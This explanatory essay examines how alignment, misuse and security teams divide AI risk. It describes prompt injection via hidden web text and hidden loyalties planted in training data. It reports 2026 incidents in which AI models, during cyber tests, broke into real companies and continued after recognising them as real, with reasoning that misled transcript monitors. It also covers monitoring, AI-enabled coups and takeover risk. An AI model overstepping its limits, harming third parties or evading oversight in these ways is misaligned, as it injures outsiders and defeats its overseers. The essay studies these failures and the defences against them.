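A committee that reviews a developer's combined protections has to rely on teams that each prepare for a different adversary. Alignment researchers guard against the model, misuse teams against users, and security engineers against outsiders who break in and insiders who abuse their access. Anthropic divides its work in much the same way.

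Each kind of work is simpler if it assumes that the other two adversaries aren't a problem:

| | The model | The user | Outside attackers and insiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Alignment** | May pursue the wrong goal | Gives instructions in good faith | Haven't tampered with the training |
| **Misuse safeguards** | Has no harmful aims of its own | May want to do harm | Haven't switched the safeguards off |
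| **Security** | Is property to protect | Stays within the access they were given | May steal or sabotage the model |

Most people in the field know that these assumptions are simplifications. A researcher testing whether a training method works has no reason to simulate a security breach at the same time. But the assumptions cause trouble when a harm involves two of the adversaries at once, or when one of them appears in an unexpected role.

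### Hidden instructions and hidden loyalties

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotel prices, and one hotel's web page contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the user's emails to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An agent that obeys is working against its own user, but a filter that looks for malicious requests won't catch this, because the user's request was innocent. Nobody broke into the developer's systems. The model also isn't pursuing a goal of its own, since it is following instructions as it was trained to do, but from the wrong person.

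Each team could do something about this. Alignment researchers can train models to treat text on a web page as information rather than instructions, safeguards staff can scan the pages, and security engineers can require the user's approval before an agent sends anything. None of these is obviously the main remedy, so each team can reasonably expect another to provide it.

A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has deliberately trained it to secretly serve a particular person or group. For example, an employee might add training examples that teach a model to favour the employee's interests in certain rare circumstances and behave normally otherwise. Security staff would see an authorised employee editing files that are part of their job, and alignment testers would see a well-behaved model unless they happened to recreate those circumstances. The best clue might be the record of who changed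 which data, but security staff keep that record, while alignment staff are the most likely to recognise a strange training example.

The insider could also be senior. If a chief executive ordered the hidden loyalty, the security team would report to the person it needed to stop.

### Break-ins during tests

In a third kind of crossing case, an agent attacks a real company during a developer's test. In 2026 this happened to several developers that used the same contractor, Irregular, which tests models' hacking ability. In its "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden text. Some exercises had a live internet connection that the developers didn't know about.

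After OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), from 30 July, describes break-ins at three organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. This happened in four separate runs. In each, the model's written reasoning eventually acknowledged that the system was real, but the model carried on.
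- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in the Python language. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked another organisation's machine in January. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally made the exercise impossible, then tried eight times to leave it but couldn't. A much wider search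 of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Meta's case became public on 5 August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's statement that a model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service after Irregular inadvertently gave the model internet access. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed the company's internal systems.

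Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. Google confirmed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In one case the model guessed a password, and in the others it used login details it found in public repositories. Google says Gemini stopped each time after it identified the companies as real.

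These events were rare enough for an ordinary review to miss. The first three Claude incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of seeing any of the six.

Misuse safeguards could have prevented the incidents. Anthropic turns off its cyber classifiers, which block requests for help with hacking, when it measures what a model can do. It later tested the classifiers from three newer models on the first three incidents, and each flagged more than 40% of the model's turns. A single flag is enough to end a session, so classifiers designed to stop malicious users would also have stopped a model that no malicious user was directing. They were off because they would have ended the legitimate part of the exercise too.

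### Who was responsible?

Irregular, which built the exercises, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it left internet access on unintentionally, and it attributes the clash of names to human oversight. It adds that the model's instructions gave the target's internal addresses, and that nothing told the model to attack the real company. Anthropic says that none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope, and that all of them wrongly told Claude it had no internet access. Both accounts could be accurate, since the instructions might have said where to find the target without saying that everywhere else was off limits.

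The developers explained the failures differently. Meta pointed to Irregular's mistake. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said its case wasn't misalignment, and that it had no need to announce it because its safety checks had worked. Anthropic said in July that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

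By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about alignment. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and edited the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that its reasoning was biased towards treating everything as a simulation, and that it was willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

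They also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and because a model that called the environment fake was right. The gap between the models is more informative, and Anthropic thinks one of its decisions contributed to it. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure instead of working around a legitimate obstacle, and another version without them. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it, but the company now calls removing the exercises a mistake.

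Irregular was therefore responsible for the open connection, and the developers for relying on it without checking. For the Claude incidents, Anthropic was also responsible for how its models behaved once they were online. Meta and Google have said too little publicly for outsiders to judge their models' behaviour. The developers had the most control, since they trained the models, decided to test them without safeguards and chose the contractor.

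Two American legislators have also rejected the contractor's mistake as a full explanation. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. The Office of Representative Casar told Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

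### Where the published frameworks would put these cases

Developers publish frameworks that list the severe risks they track. Most categories describe a type of harm or ability, so an incident with several causes can fit more than one category, or none.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report uses four threat models. Three of them, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), are misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and non-novel chemical and biological weapons. The Claude break-ins fit best under misalignment. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Skill at breaking into a company would count as cybersecurity, but none of the three categories covers a model's willingness to do it.

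Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covered misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. The Gemini case is hard to classify under it, because no user misused the model and Google denies that the model was misaligned. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, specifies four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A break-in during a test could count as loss of control or cyber offence. A hidden loyalty is harder to classify, since a model that secretly obeys someone isn't out of control.

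A risk can have its own category and still be only partly covered. Biological weapons appear in all these documents, yet The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers were not running on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are neither members of the public nor intruders, so they are easy to overlook in a system designed around those two groups.

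### What the companies changed

Anthropic had put a lot of effort into security before it found the break-ins. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company-wide drive that began in April. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers moved to safeguards and security. Anthropic writes that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside companies.

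A lack of money or staff was plainly not the problem. Anthropic says its internal security posture didn't contribute to the July incidents because they happened in someone else's environment. That is true, but it depends on where the company draws the boundary of its own security, and that boundary also excludes the people whose systems Claude broke into.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations and, more briefly, its own. It also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It built a monitor that blocks a model's action if the model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then ends the run and alerts a person. Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to follow a set of practices:

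- They check before each evaluation that the test environment has no internet access, unless the test really needs it.
- They confirm that the exercise has a solution, because models look for other routes when a task is impossible.
- They state which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that might be false.
- They monitor each run live and stop it if the model goes outside the limits.

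These practices fit the failures well. The third would probably have helped even if the connection had stayed open, since the original prompt contained a false statement about the environment and no rule about what to do if that statement was wrong. Anthropic reports that its new monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents. But it built them after seeing those incidents, so this is weak evidence that they would catch the next unfamiliar failure.

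An older monitor that reads transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about half. A monitoring team that assumed the reasoning was honest would have had to learn from alignment researchers that this assumption was unsafe.

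Irregular has promised a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up with customers, more manual review and an internal team to challenge its assumptions. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objects that the company gave no dates, named no one responsible for the fixes and gave outsiders no way to verify them. Anthropic gave much more detail in its August post, but it didn't say which of its teams is now responsible for third-party tests either.

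Outside scrutiny has increased. METR agreed to investigate the four Claude incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff, and *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a further step in October. The usual arrangement was much weaker. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

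### Would a merged team do better?

Specialised alignment, misuse and security teams with clear handovers would arguably work better than one merged team. Isolating a network and interpreting a model's reasoning take different skills, and few people have both. Separate teams can also check each other's work, while a merged team with one way of thinking might overlook the same thing everywhere (a common-cause failure).

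The test incidents mostly support this reply. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and either company could have checked the isolation quickly, without reorganising a department. The April drive also brought people from several parts of Anthropic into security work, which is about as close to a merger as a large company is likely to get, and it still missed the tests at Irregular.

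A handover only works, though, if people know what the problem is and which team should take it. Anthropic first treated the break-ins as mainly operational, and needed weeks of experiments to show how much of the problem was misalignment. If the first judgement had decided which team got the case, engineers would have closed the connection and the alignment researchers might never have looked at it. Cases of prompt injection and hidden loyalties are also hard to assign, because the early evidence may not show which adversary is involved.

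Specialised teams are probably better if someone is responsible for each test, from the prompt to the contractor's network, and has the power to stop the test. That person wouldn't need to be an expert in all three fields, but would need the authority to ask each team whether its assumptions about the other two were true.

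## What would an intelligence explosion demand besides alignment?

Even if every developer fixed its tests and produced AI that reliably followed instructions, people would still have to decide which instructions to give. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people may have to make many such decisions very quickly, and that some of the most important have little to do with alignment.

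An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The early computer scientist I. J. Good proposed the idea in the 1960s. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to speed up the rest of science and technology too, so that a century's worth of change takes about a decade.

To convey the pace, they imagine the last hundred years squeezed into ten. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The speedup would be uneven, because people wouldn't think ten times faster and many institutions would keep their old schedules.

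### How a century could fit into a decade

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort, measured by how many human researchers it would take to contribute as much, could grow 25-fold a year. Each year, a model of a given ability needs about a tenth as much computing power to run, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run it on (10 × 2.5 = 25). This growth makes little difference to total research effort while AI does little research. Once AI contributes as much as people do, the total grows almost as fast as AI's contribution.

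Their conservative case assumes that training runs have stopped getting bigger and that AI doesn't speed up its own development. AI research effort then grows only fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. (One passage in the paper says ten billion, which doesn't match their table.)

To work out how much growth a century in a decade requires, they use a standard formula from economics:

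growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

S is total research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The power 0.75 reflects duplicated work among researchers working at the same time. The power −2.4 means progress gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4).

For technology to grow ten times faster, research effort must first increase about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 ≈ 10. It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because ideas get harder to find. Over ten years, the total increase is about 620-fold (21.5 × 1.4^10). MacAskill and Moorhouse round this up to 1,000, then multiply by ten to allow for experiments and equipment growing more slowly than research effort. The conservative case exceeds the resulting target of 10,000 by a factor of a thousand.

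### The assumption that carries the conclusion

The growth figures could be badly wrong without changing the result. AI effort would still come close to the 10,000-fold target if it grew only 2.5-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress in their LessWrong introduction to the paper that their conclusion doesn't depend on AI improving itself.

An intelligence explosion requires AI to do nearly all the thinking in research. If people still had to do a fifth of each project at their present speed, no amount of AI could make the project more than five times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably be able to do almost all of this work within two decades, and the decade of accelerated progress they describe begins soon after that.

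The conclusion also needs extra thinking to remain useful when experiments don't speed up. A million analysts can't finish a three-year drug trial in a week. The formula lets thinking substitute for equipment indefinitely, at a falling rate. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a harsher rule, under which each doubling of effort adds the same fixed amount to the speed of progress:

| Increase in research effort | Speed of progress under the harsher rule, before ideas get harder to find |
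| --- | --- |
| 10,000-fold (their target) | about 8 times today's |
| 10 million-fold (conservative case) | about 13 times |
| 100 trillion-fold (aggressive case) | about 25 times |

The target is now less than tenfold, and the conservative case barely exceeds it. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case "no longer seems clear" under this rule. The argument therefore depends mainly on how far thinking can replace experiments.

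They have three replies. First, fields such as mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lags, and average progress would still be fast. Second, with so much thinking available, researchers could plan each experiment extremely well, reuse old data and run simulations. Third, AIs doing research could study one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes.

The first reply supports the paper's headline claim better than it supports the dangers the paper later describes. A century of progress made up mostly of mathematics and software wouldn't produce new pathogens or asteroid mines. It could still produce very persuasive AI and automated government offices, so the challenges that depend on software would probably arrive first.

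Physical industry could speed up later, once robots can build robots. If automated factories took two years to copy themselves and three quarters of them built more factories, their number would double about every two and a half years.

### Challenges besides AI takeover

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if people's decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference between extinction and the best achievable outcome. That is a low bar, so their list is long. They leave takeover by misaligned AI mostly to other writers. The main remaining items are:

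- **Destructive technologies.** Cheaper gene synthesis could let more people make engineered pathogens. Enough insect-sized drones to kill everyone on Earth could fit inside one large aircraft hangar.
- **Concentration of power.** A ruler with an automated army and civil service wouldn't need many people's support.
- **Locked-in values.** A regime could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and replace its workforce with fresh copies for ever.
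- **Digital minds.** Companies may create huge numbers of AI systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious or what people owe them.
- **Space resources.** The first country or company to build industry in space could come to dominate the others without attacking them.
- **Collective reasoning.** AI could argue skilfully for any falsehood. People might also become so wary of persuasion that they ignore good arguments.

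The challenges also include competitive pressure to hand society's functions over to AI, the mechanism behind gradual disempowerment. An AI system that pursues its users' goals would help with many of these challenges, for example by designing vaccines or warning about dangers. But alignment alone isn't enough to handle those involving power, digital minds and space.

A developer's interests can conflict with finding out the truth about digital minds. A company that sells AI companions profits if they seem to have feelings. But it also has a reason to train them to deny being conscious or to say that they enjoy serving people, because that avoids awkward questions about their treatment. A system that gives the answer its developer wanted is aligned in the sense used here, but its answer is poor evidence about whether it can suffer.

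Deciding that some AI systems matter morally would raise further problems. Suppose a country with 10 million human voters gives each copy of a digital being one vote. A single being that doubled its numbers 24 times would have nearly 17 million votes. Refusing all AI systems a vote would avoid this, but it could leave an enormous population with no say in how people treat it. An aligned adviser could explain the options, but like any other system asked to do moral philosophy, it would have no established answers to check its conclusions against.

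Space resources create a conflict between principals, as in the lake example, where two faithful fishing agents left both companies poorer. Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so industry in space could eventually dwarf industry on Earth. A small lead could also grow if growth itself accelerates. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy example, two countries follow the same growth curve, but one is a year ahead. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the other's after one year, and about 150 times as large after two.

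If each country's AI is aligned with its own government, it will help that government reach superintelligence first. An AI system might also propose a fair treaty, but each month the leading country would have less reason to sign it.

### AI-enabled coups

Concentration of power has the most developed treatment of any item on the list. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that even established democracies are at risk. They focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

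Coups today require many people's cooperation, and any soldier or official involved can refuse or warn someone. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.004% (0.99^1,000). If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%. Real conspirators choose people they trust, so the first figure is too low, but replacing most participants with AI would still remove a powerful check.

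Forethought, which published the report, lists three ways AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could openly build an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could train AI to have hidden loyalties, the problem that alignment and security teams find hard to assign. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the AI systems most useful for taking power, and so could out-plan everyone else.

Alignment alone would prevent none of these, and it could even remove a deterrent. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong points out that plotters would have to trust their AI with enormous power while having few people to control it, which would make it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power for itself. Sensible plotters should therefore fear their own AI, and solving alignment would make their plan safer for them.

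The obvious remedies belong to different parts of the field. Alignment researchers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, but a legislature would have to say which orders those are and stop a president from having the training changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties to keep access to the most advanced AI, so that no small group has it alone. But wider access also gives more people dangerous abilities, which misuse teams try to prevent.

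### Why not leave it to aligned superintelligence?

There's a good argument for postponing all this work. AI far more capable than people could study digital consciousness or draft a space treaty better and faster than today's researchers, and answers from 2026 may look naive by comparison. If alignment fails, the answers won't matter. Paul Christiano, who argued a decade earlier for treating metaphilosophy and control as separate problems, puts the chance of an AI takeover near 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, according to the introduction to his 2026 lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He hopes people will do better, but anyone who accepts the figure has a strong reason to put alignment first.

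MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that help from aligned superintelligence may come too late. Some challenges will arise before it exists. A coup, for example, might need only AI that is excellent at hacking and planning. In other cases, the help would arrive in time to identify the best solution but not to carry it out. Their examples are slow-moving institutions, which people need to start improving beforehand, and agreements to share power.

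Agreements to share power are easier to reach while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two rival countries have equal chances of leading, and the leader will get 90% of the benefits. Each expects 50% on average, so a country that dislikes risk would prefer a guaranteed half. Once one of them knows it is ahead, the same agreement would reduce its share from 90% to 50%. A superintelligent adviser could explain how fair the deal was, but the leader would no longer have a selfish reason to accept it.

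Early decisions can also set precedents, as the first rules of the internet did. Applying these tests to the list suggests that most challenges contain some questions that can wait and some that can't:

| Challenge | Could wait for AI's help | Has an earlier deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destructive technologies | Defences against weapons nobody can build yet | Protective equipment and systems that detect new pathogens |
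| Concentration of power | The details of later constitutions | Rules about whom military and government AI obeys |
| Locked-in values | Which values are best | Stopping anyone from making their own values permanent |
| Digital minds | What consciousness is, and what counts as death for a copy | The first laws and company practices |
| Space resources | Who should settle distant stars | An agreement reached before anyone has a decisive lead |
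| Collective reasoning | Judging radical new ideas | Reliable tools for checking claims, which people already trust |

The theoretical questions can mostly wait, provided nobody acts on a bad answer first. Wei Dai received a similar reply about philosophy, that people can put it off if they keep AI correctable. Both replies assume that someone will protect the people who will decide later.

It therefore makes sense to postpone a large part of the list. Postponing makes least sense for questions of power, since whoever takes control early could also decide what happens to digital minds and space. But acting early is risky too, because a hasty law on the rights of AI systems could set a bad precedent. Rules with a fixed expiry date would reduce that risk.

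### The evidence in late 2026

The question has become more urgent since MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote. On 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Davidson, who co-wrote the report on coups.

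According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reports that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

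Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on the returns to research, usually written *r*. This is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total past research effort doubles. In a simple model with fixed hardware, where AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

- If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer, and the acceleration fizzles out.
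- If *r* is 1, each doubling takes the same time.
- If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 21% less time, so progress is about ten times faster after ten doublings.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of accelerating progress at roughly even. *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, 董's Chinese account of the September paper, reports central estimates of *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9 from past work in three areas of AI research. If those returns persisted after full automation, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half. But past AI researchers also had more and more computing power for their experiments, so the returns could be lower if the number of researchers grows much faster than the supply of computers.

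The 26% figure calls for caution because Anthropic defined the measure, reported the result and, according to its September post on the pace of AI development, used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also measures AI's share of the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The speedup could be smaller if people spend time checking the results, or larger if AI also helps with the other 74%.

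Others doubt that a feedback loop has begun. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a policy centre at Georgetown University, says that some observers see the beginning of the loop that Good described, while others look at the same facts and see ordinary tools, like a spreadsheet that replaces paper. The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) agreed that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly, but disagreed about when this would happen and how to govern it. *Should we pace AI self-improvement* cites a simple METR forecast that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but says the evidence about AI's effect on the speed of research is still unclear.

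According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), Chan and colleagues say an intelligence explosion hasn't started but that the newest systems are probably approaching the tipping point. They name several factors that hold it back: models still disobey instructions and cheat, data and computing power are scarce, and training a large model takes three months or more.

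Their evidence mainly concerns how fast AI itself improves, the part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that already had a margin for error. It doesn't show how quickly AI could speed up chemistry or medicine. But faster AI progress alone would bring forward the challenges that depend on software, including coups.

### Who has taken up which challenge

Takeover by misaligned AI and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks are the best-covered problems, since the leading developers have teams and published frameworks for them. But those teams work on their own company's systems, and none is responsible for preparing a country's hospitals for an engineered pandemic.

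Chan and colleagues would give governments a large share of the remaining work. They propose auditors inside the leading AI companies, compulsory reports on how much research AI does, a limit on how fast AI's abilities grow, and emergency plans for pandemics, cyber attacks and mass unemployment. They also want citizens and branches of government to be able to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI, which would help against coups. Exame reports that they worry their own proposals, if badly designed, could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

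These are recommendations, and nobody is accountable if governments ignore them. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so their signatures don't bind their employers.

Researchers, including Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, now study concentration of power, and this work has some prominent support. But the problem still has no owner with authority over the people likely to plot a power grab. Appointing one is particularly hard here because those people include heads of state and company chief executives, who would normally make the appointment.

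The September paper's published summary does not mention digital minds, space resources or locked-in values. Leaving them out of a short list of urgent priorities is reasonable, and it doesn't show that nobody works on them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids countries to claim territory in space, although governments disagree about who may own what a company mines there. Responsibility for digital minds is harder to assign, since the companies best placed to study them also own them and profit from their work.

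## What have surveys of the field found neglected?

Most of the evidence so far that a problem lacks an owner comes from people who work on that problem or wish that others would. They may well be right, but researchers tend to think their own subject is neglected. Surveys of the whole field are a useful check because they start with a list of topics and count something for each, usually papers, people or expert opinions. These counts provide little information about funding.

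### Counting what researchers publish

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) is one of the largest recent surveys of the field. It is the third annual review by Arb Research, with funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Arb collected more than 2,000 links to papers, posts and organisations, and kept about 700, nearly all from the year to 30 November 2025. It calls the review shallow partly because it spent only about two hours on each entry.

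*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* sorts the field's work into research agendas, meaning clusters with similar methods, aims or people. Some agendas are far larger than others. Sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into concepts that people can interpret, has 44 listed outputs, while debate has six and Scientist AI has two. The review estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", the ordinary training that companies use to improve a model's answers. Its *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) puts the staff on that agenda at between 2 and 20.

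The review's website also lists problems and counts the agendas that might help with each. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six for the difficulty of building a capable system that accepts correction. These counts are a rough guide to neglect, because the list of problems comes from one researcher's 2023 post, the matches between agendas and problems are best guesses, and an agenda with 500 staff counts the same as one with two.

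A map of agendas also leaves out problems that have no agenda. The review has an entry for classifiers, monitors and other safeguards that operate while a model is in use, but none for whether safeguards fail together. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the study of mistakes that models share, appears under weak-to-strong generalisation, so someone who looked only at the headings would wrongly conclude that nobody had worked on the subject. The review has no entry for AI's philosophical competence either. The closest is agent foundations, whose researchers use philosophy to understand AI but don't study how well AI does philosophy.

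The authors tried to include early and obscure work, but say they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write papers about. They also left out misuse, policy and society's resilience. Their counts contain some errors too. A commenter who said that one entry covered their own group's work reported that the three titles listed there appeared to have been invented by a language model.

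*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) is an earlier count that covered only papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found few or no papers on multi-agent safety, and didn't expect the companies' incentives to lead to many more. The count is now out of date, and it excluded unpublished research. A company might test groups of agents but publish nothing, for fear of helping attackers or competitors.

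### Asking experts what deserves more work

In a later IAPS survey, *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate technical research areas from a list of 105. An area was important if solving it would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of economic damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. Experts rated importance and tractability from 1 to 5, and an area's "promise" score was the product of its two average ratings.

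The top area was forecasting how particular abilities emerge as models grow, which scored 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). But only three people rated its importance. If one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, its score would have dropped to about 18.4, below the area in fifth place. O'Brien and colleagues rightly warn that the results are only directional.

Research on interactions between agents consistently ranked highly, and the researchers recommend funding places to test them. Experts also rated eight areas as important but too hard to advance with $10 million in two years. These involved either security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software, or a deep understanding of what happens inside models. These areas probably need larger and longer programmes, so disappointing results from a small grant would not show that the work was hopeless.

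The survey was better at comparing established areas than at finding neglected ones. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written important papers in each area, asked them to rate only what they knew, and dropped areas with two or fewer ratings. These choices were reasonable, and the team invited 45 more people when some categories received few responses. But an area with no papers has no authors to invite, and an area with hardly any experts may be dropped because too few people can rate it.

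Their ratings also don't measure how much work already exists, so an area can be rated promising and already be fairly crowded. Monitoring AI agents came fourth, although *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 22 outputs on controlling untrusted models and 17 on monitoring models' written reasoning. The survey deliberately excluded governance and social questions, so gradual disempowerment had little chance of coming out as a priority.

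Other maps list priorities without ranking them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus didn't rank research directions. The 2026 edition calls for testing groups of agents, which is good evidence that its authors consider this worthwhile but doesn't show how little of it happens. A list can also reflect one person's experience. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, written by a postdoctoral researcher, says it is probably biased towards the areas its author knows best.

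### A panel of 272 experts

The broadest survey of opinion, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The team, mainly from MIT and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

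The experts considered 24 risks from a taxonomy built from 74 earlier frameworks. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once for business as usual and once for a world where governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The top level, catastrophic harm, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy.

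| The five most severe risks | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

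Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Even with precautions, no risk fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%. Two of those five were environmental harm and the combined risk of inequality and unemployment.

These percentages are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried. Only 0.05 points separate first and fifth place in the severity ranking.

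Power centralisation also stood out when the whole panel chose their top three concerns, with 23.5% including it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because those who develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The category covers unfair distribution of wealth as well as concentration of power, so the 18% isn't an estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled coup.

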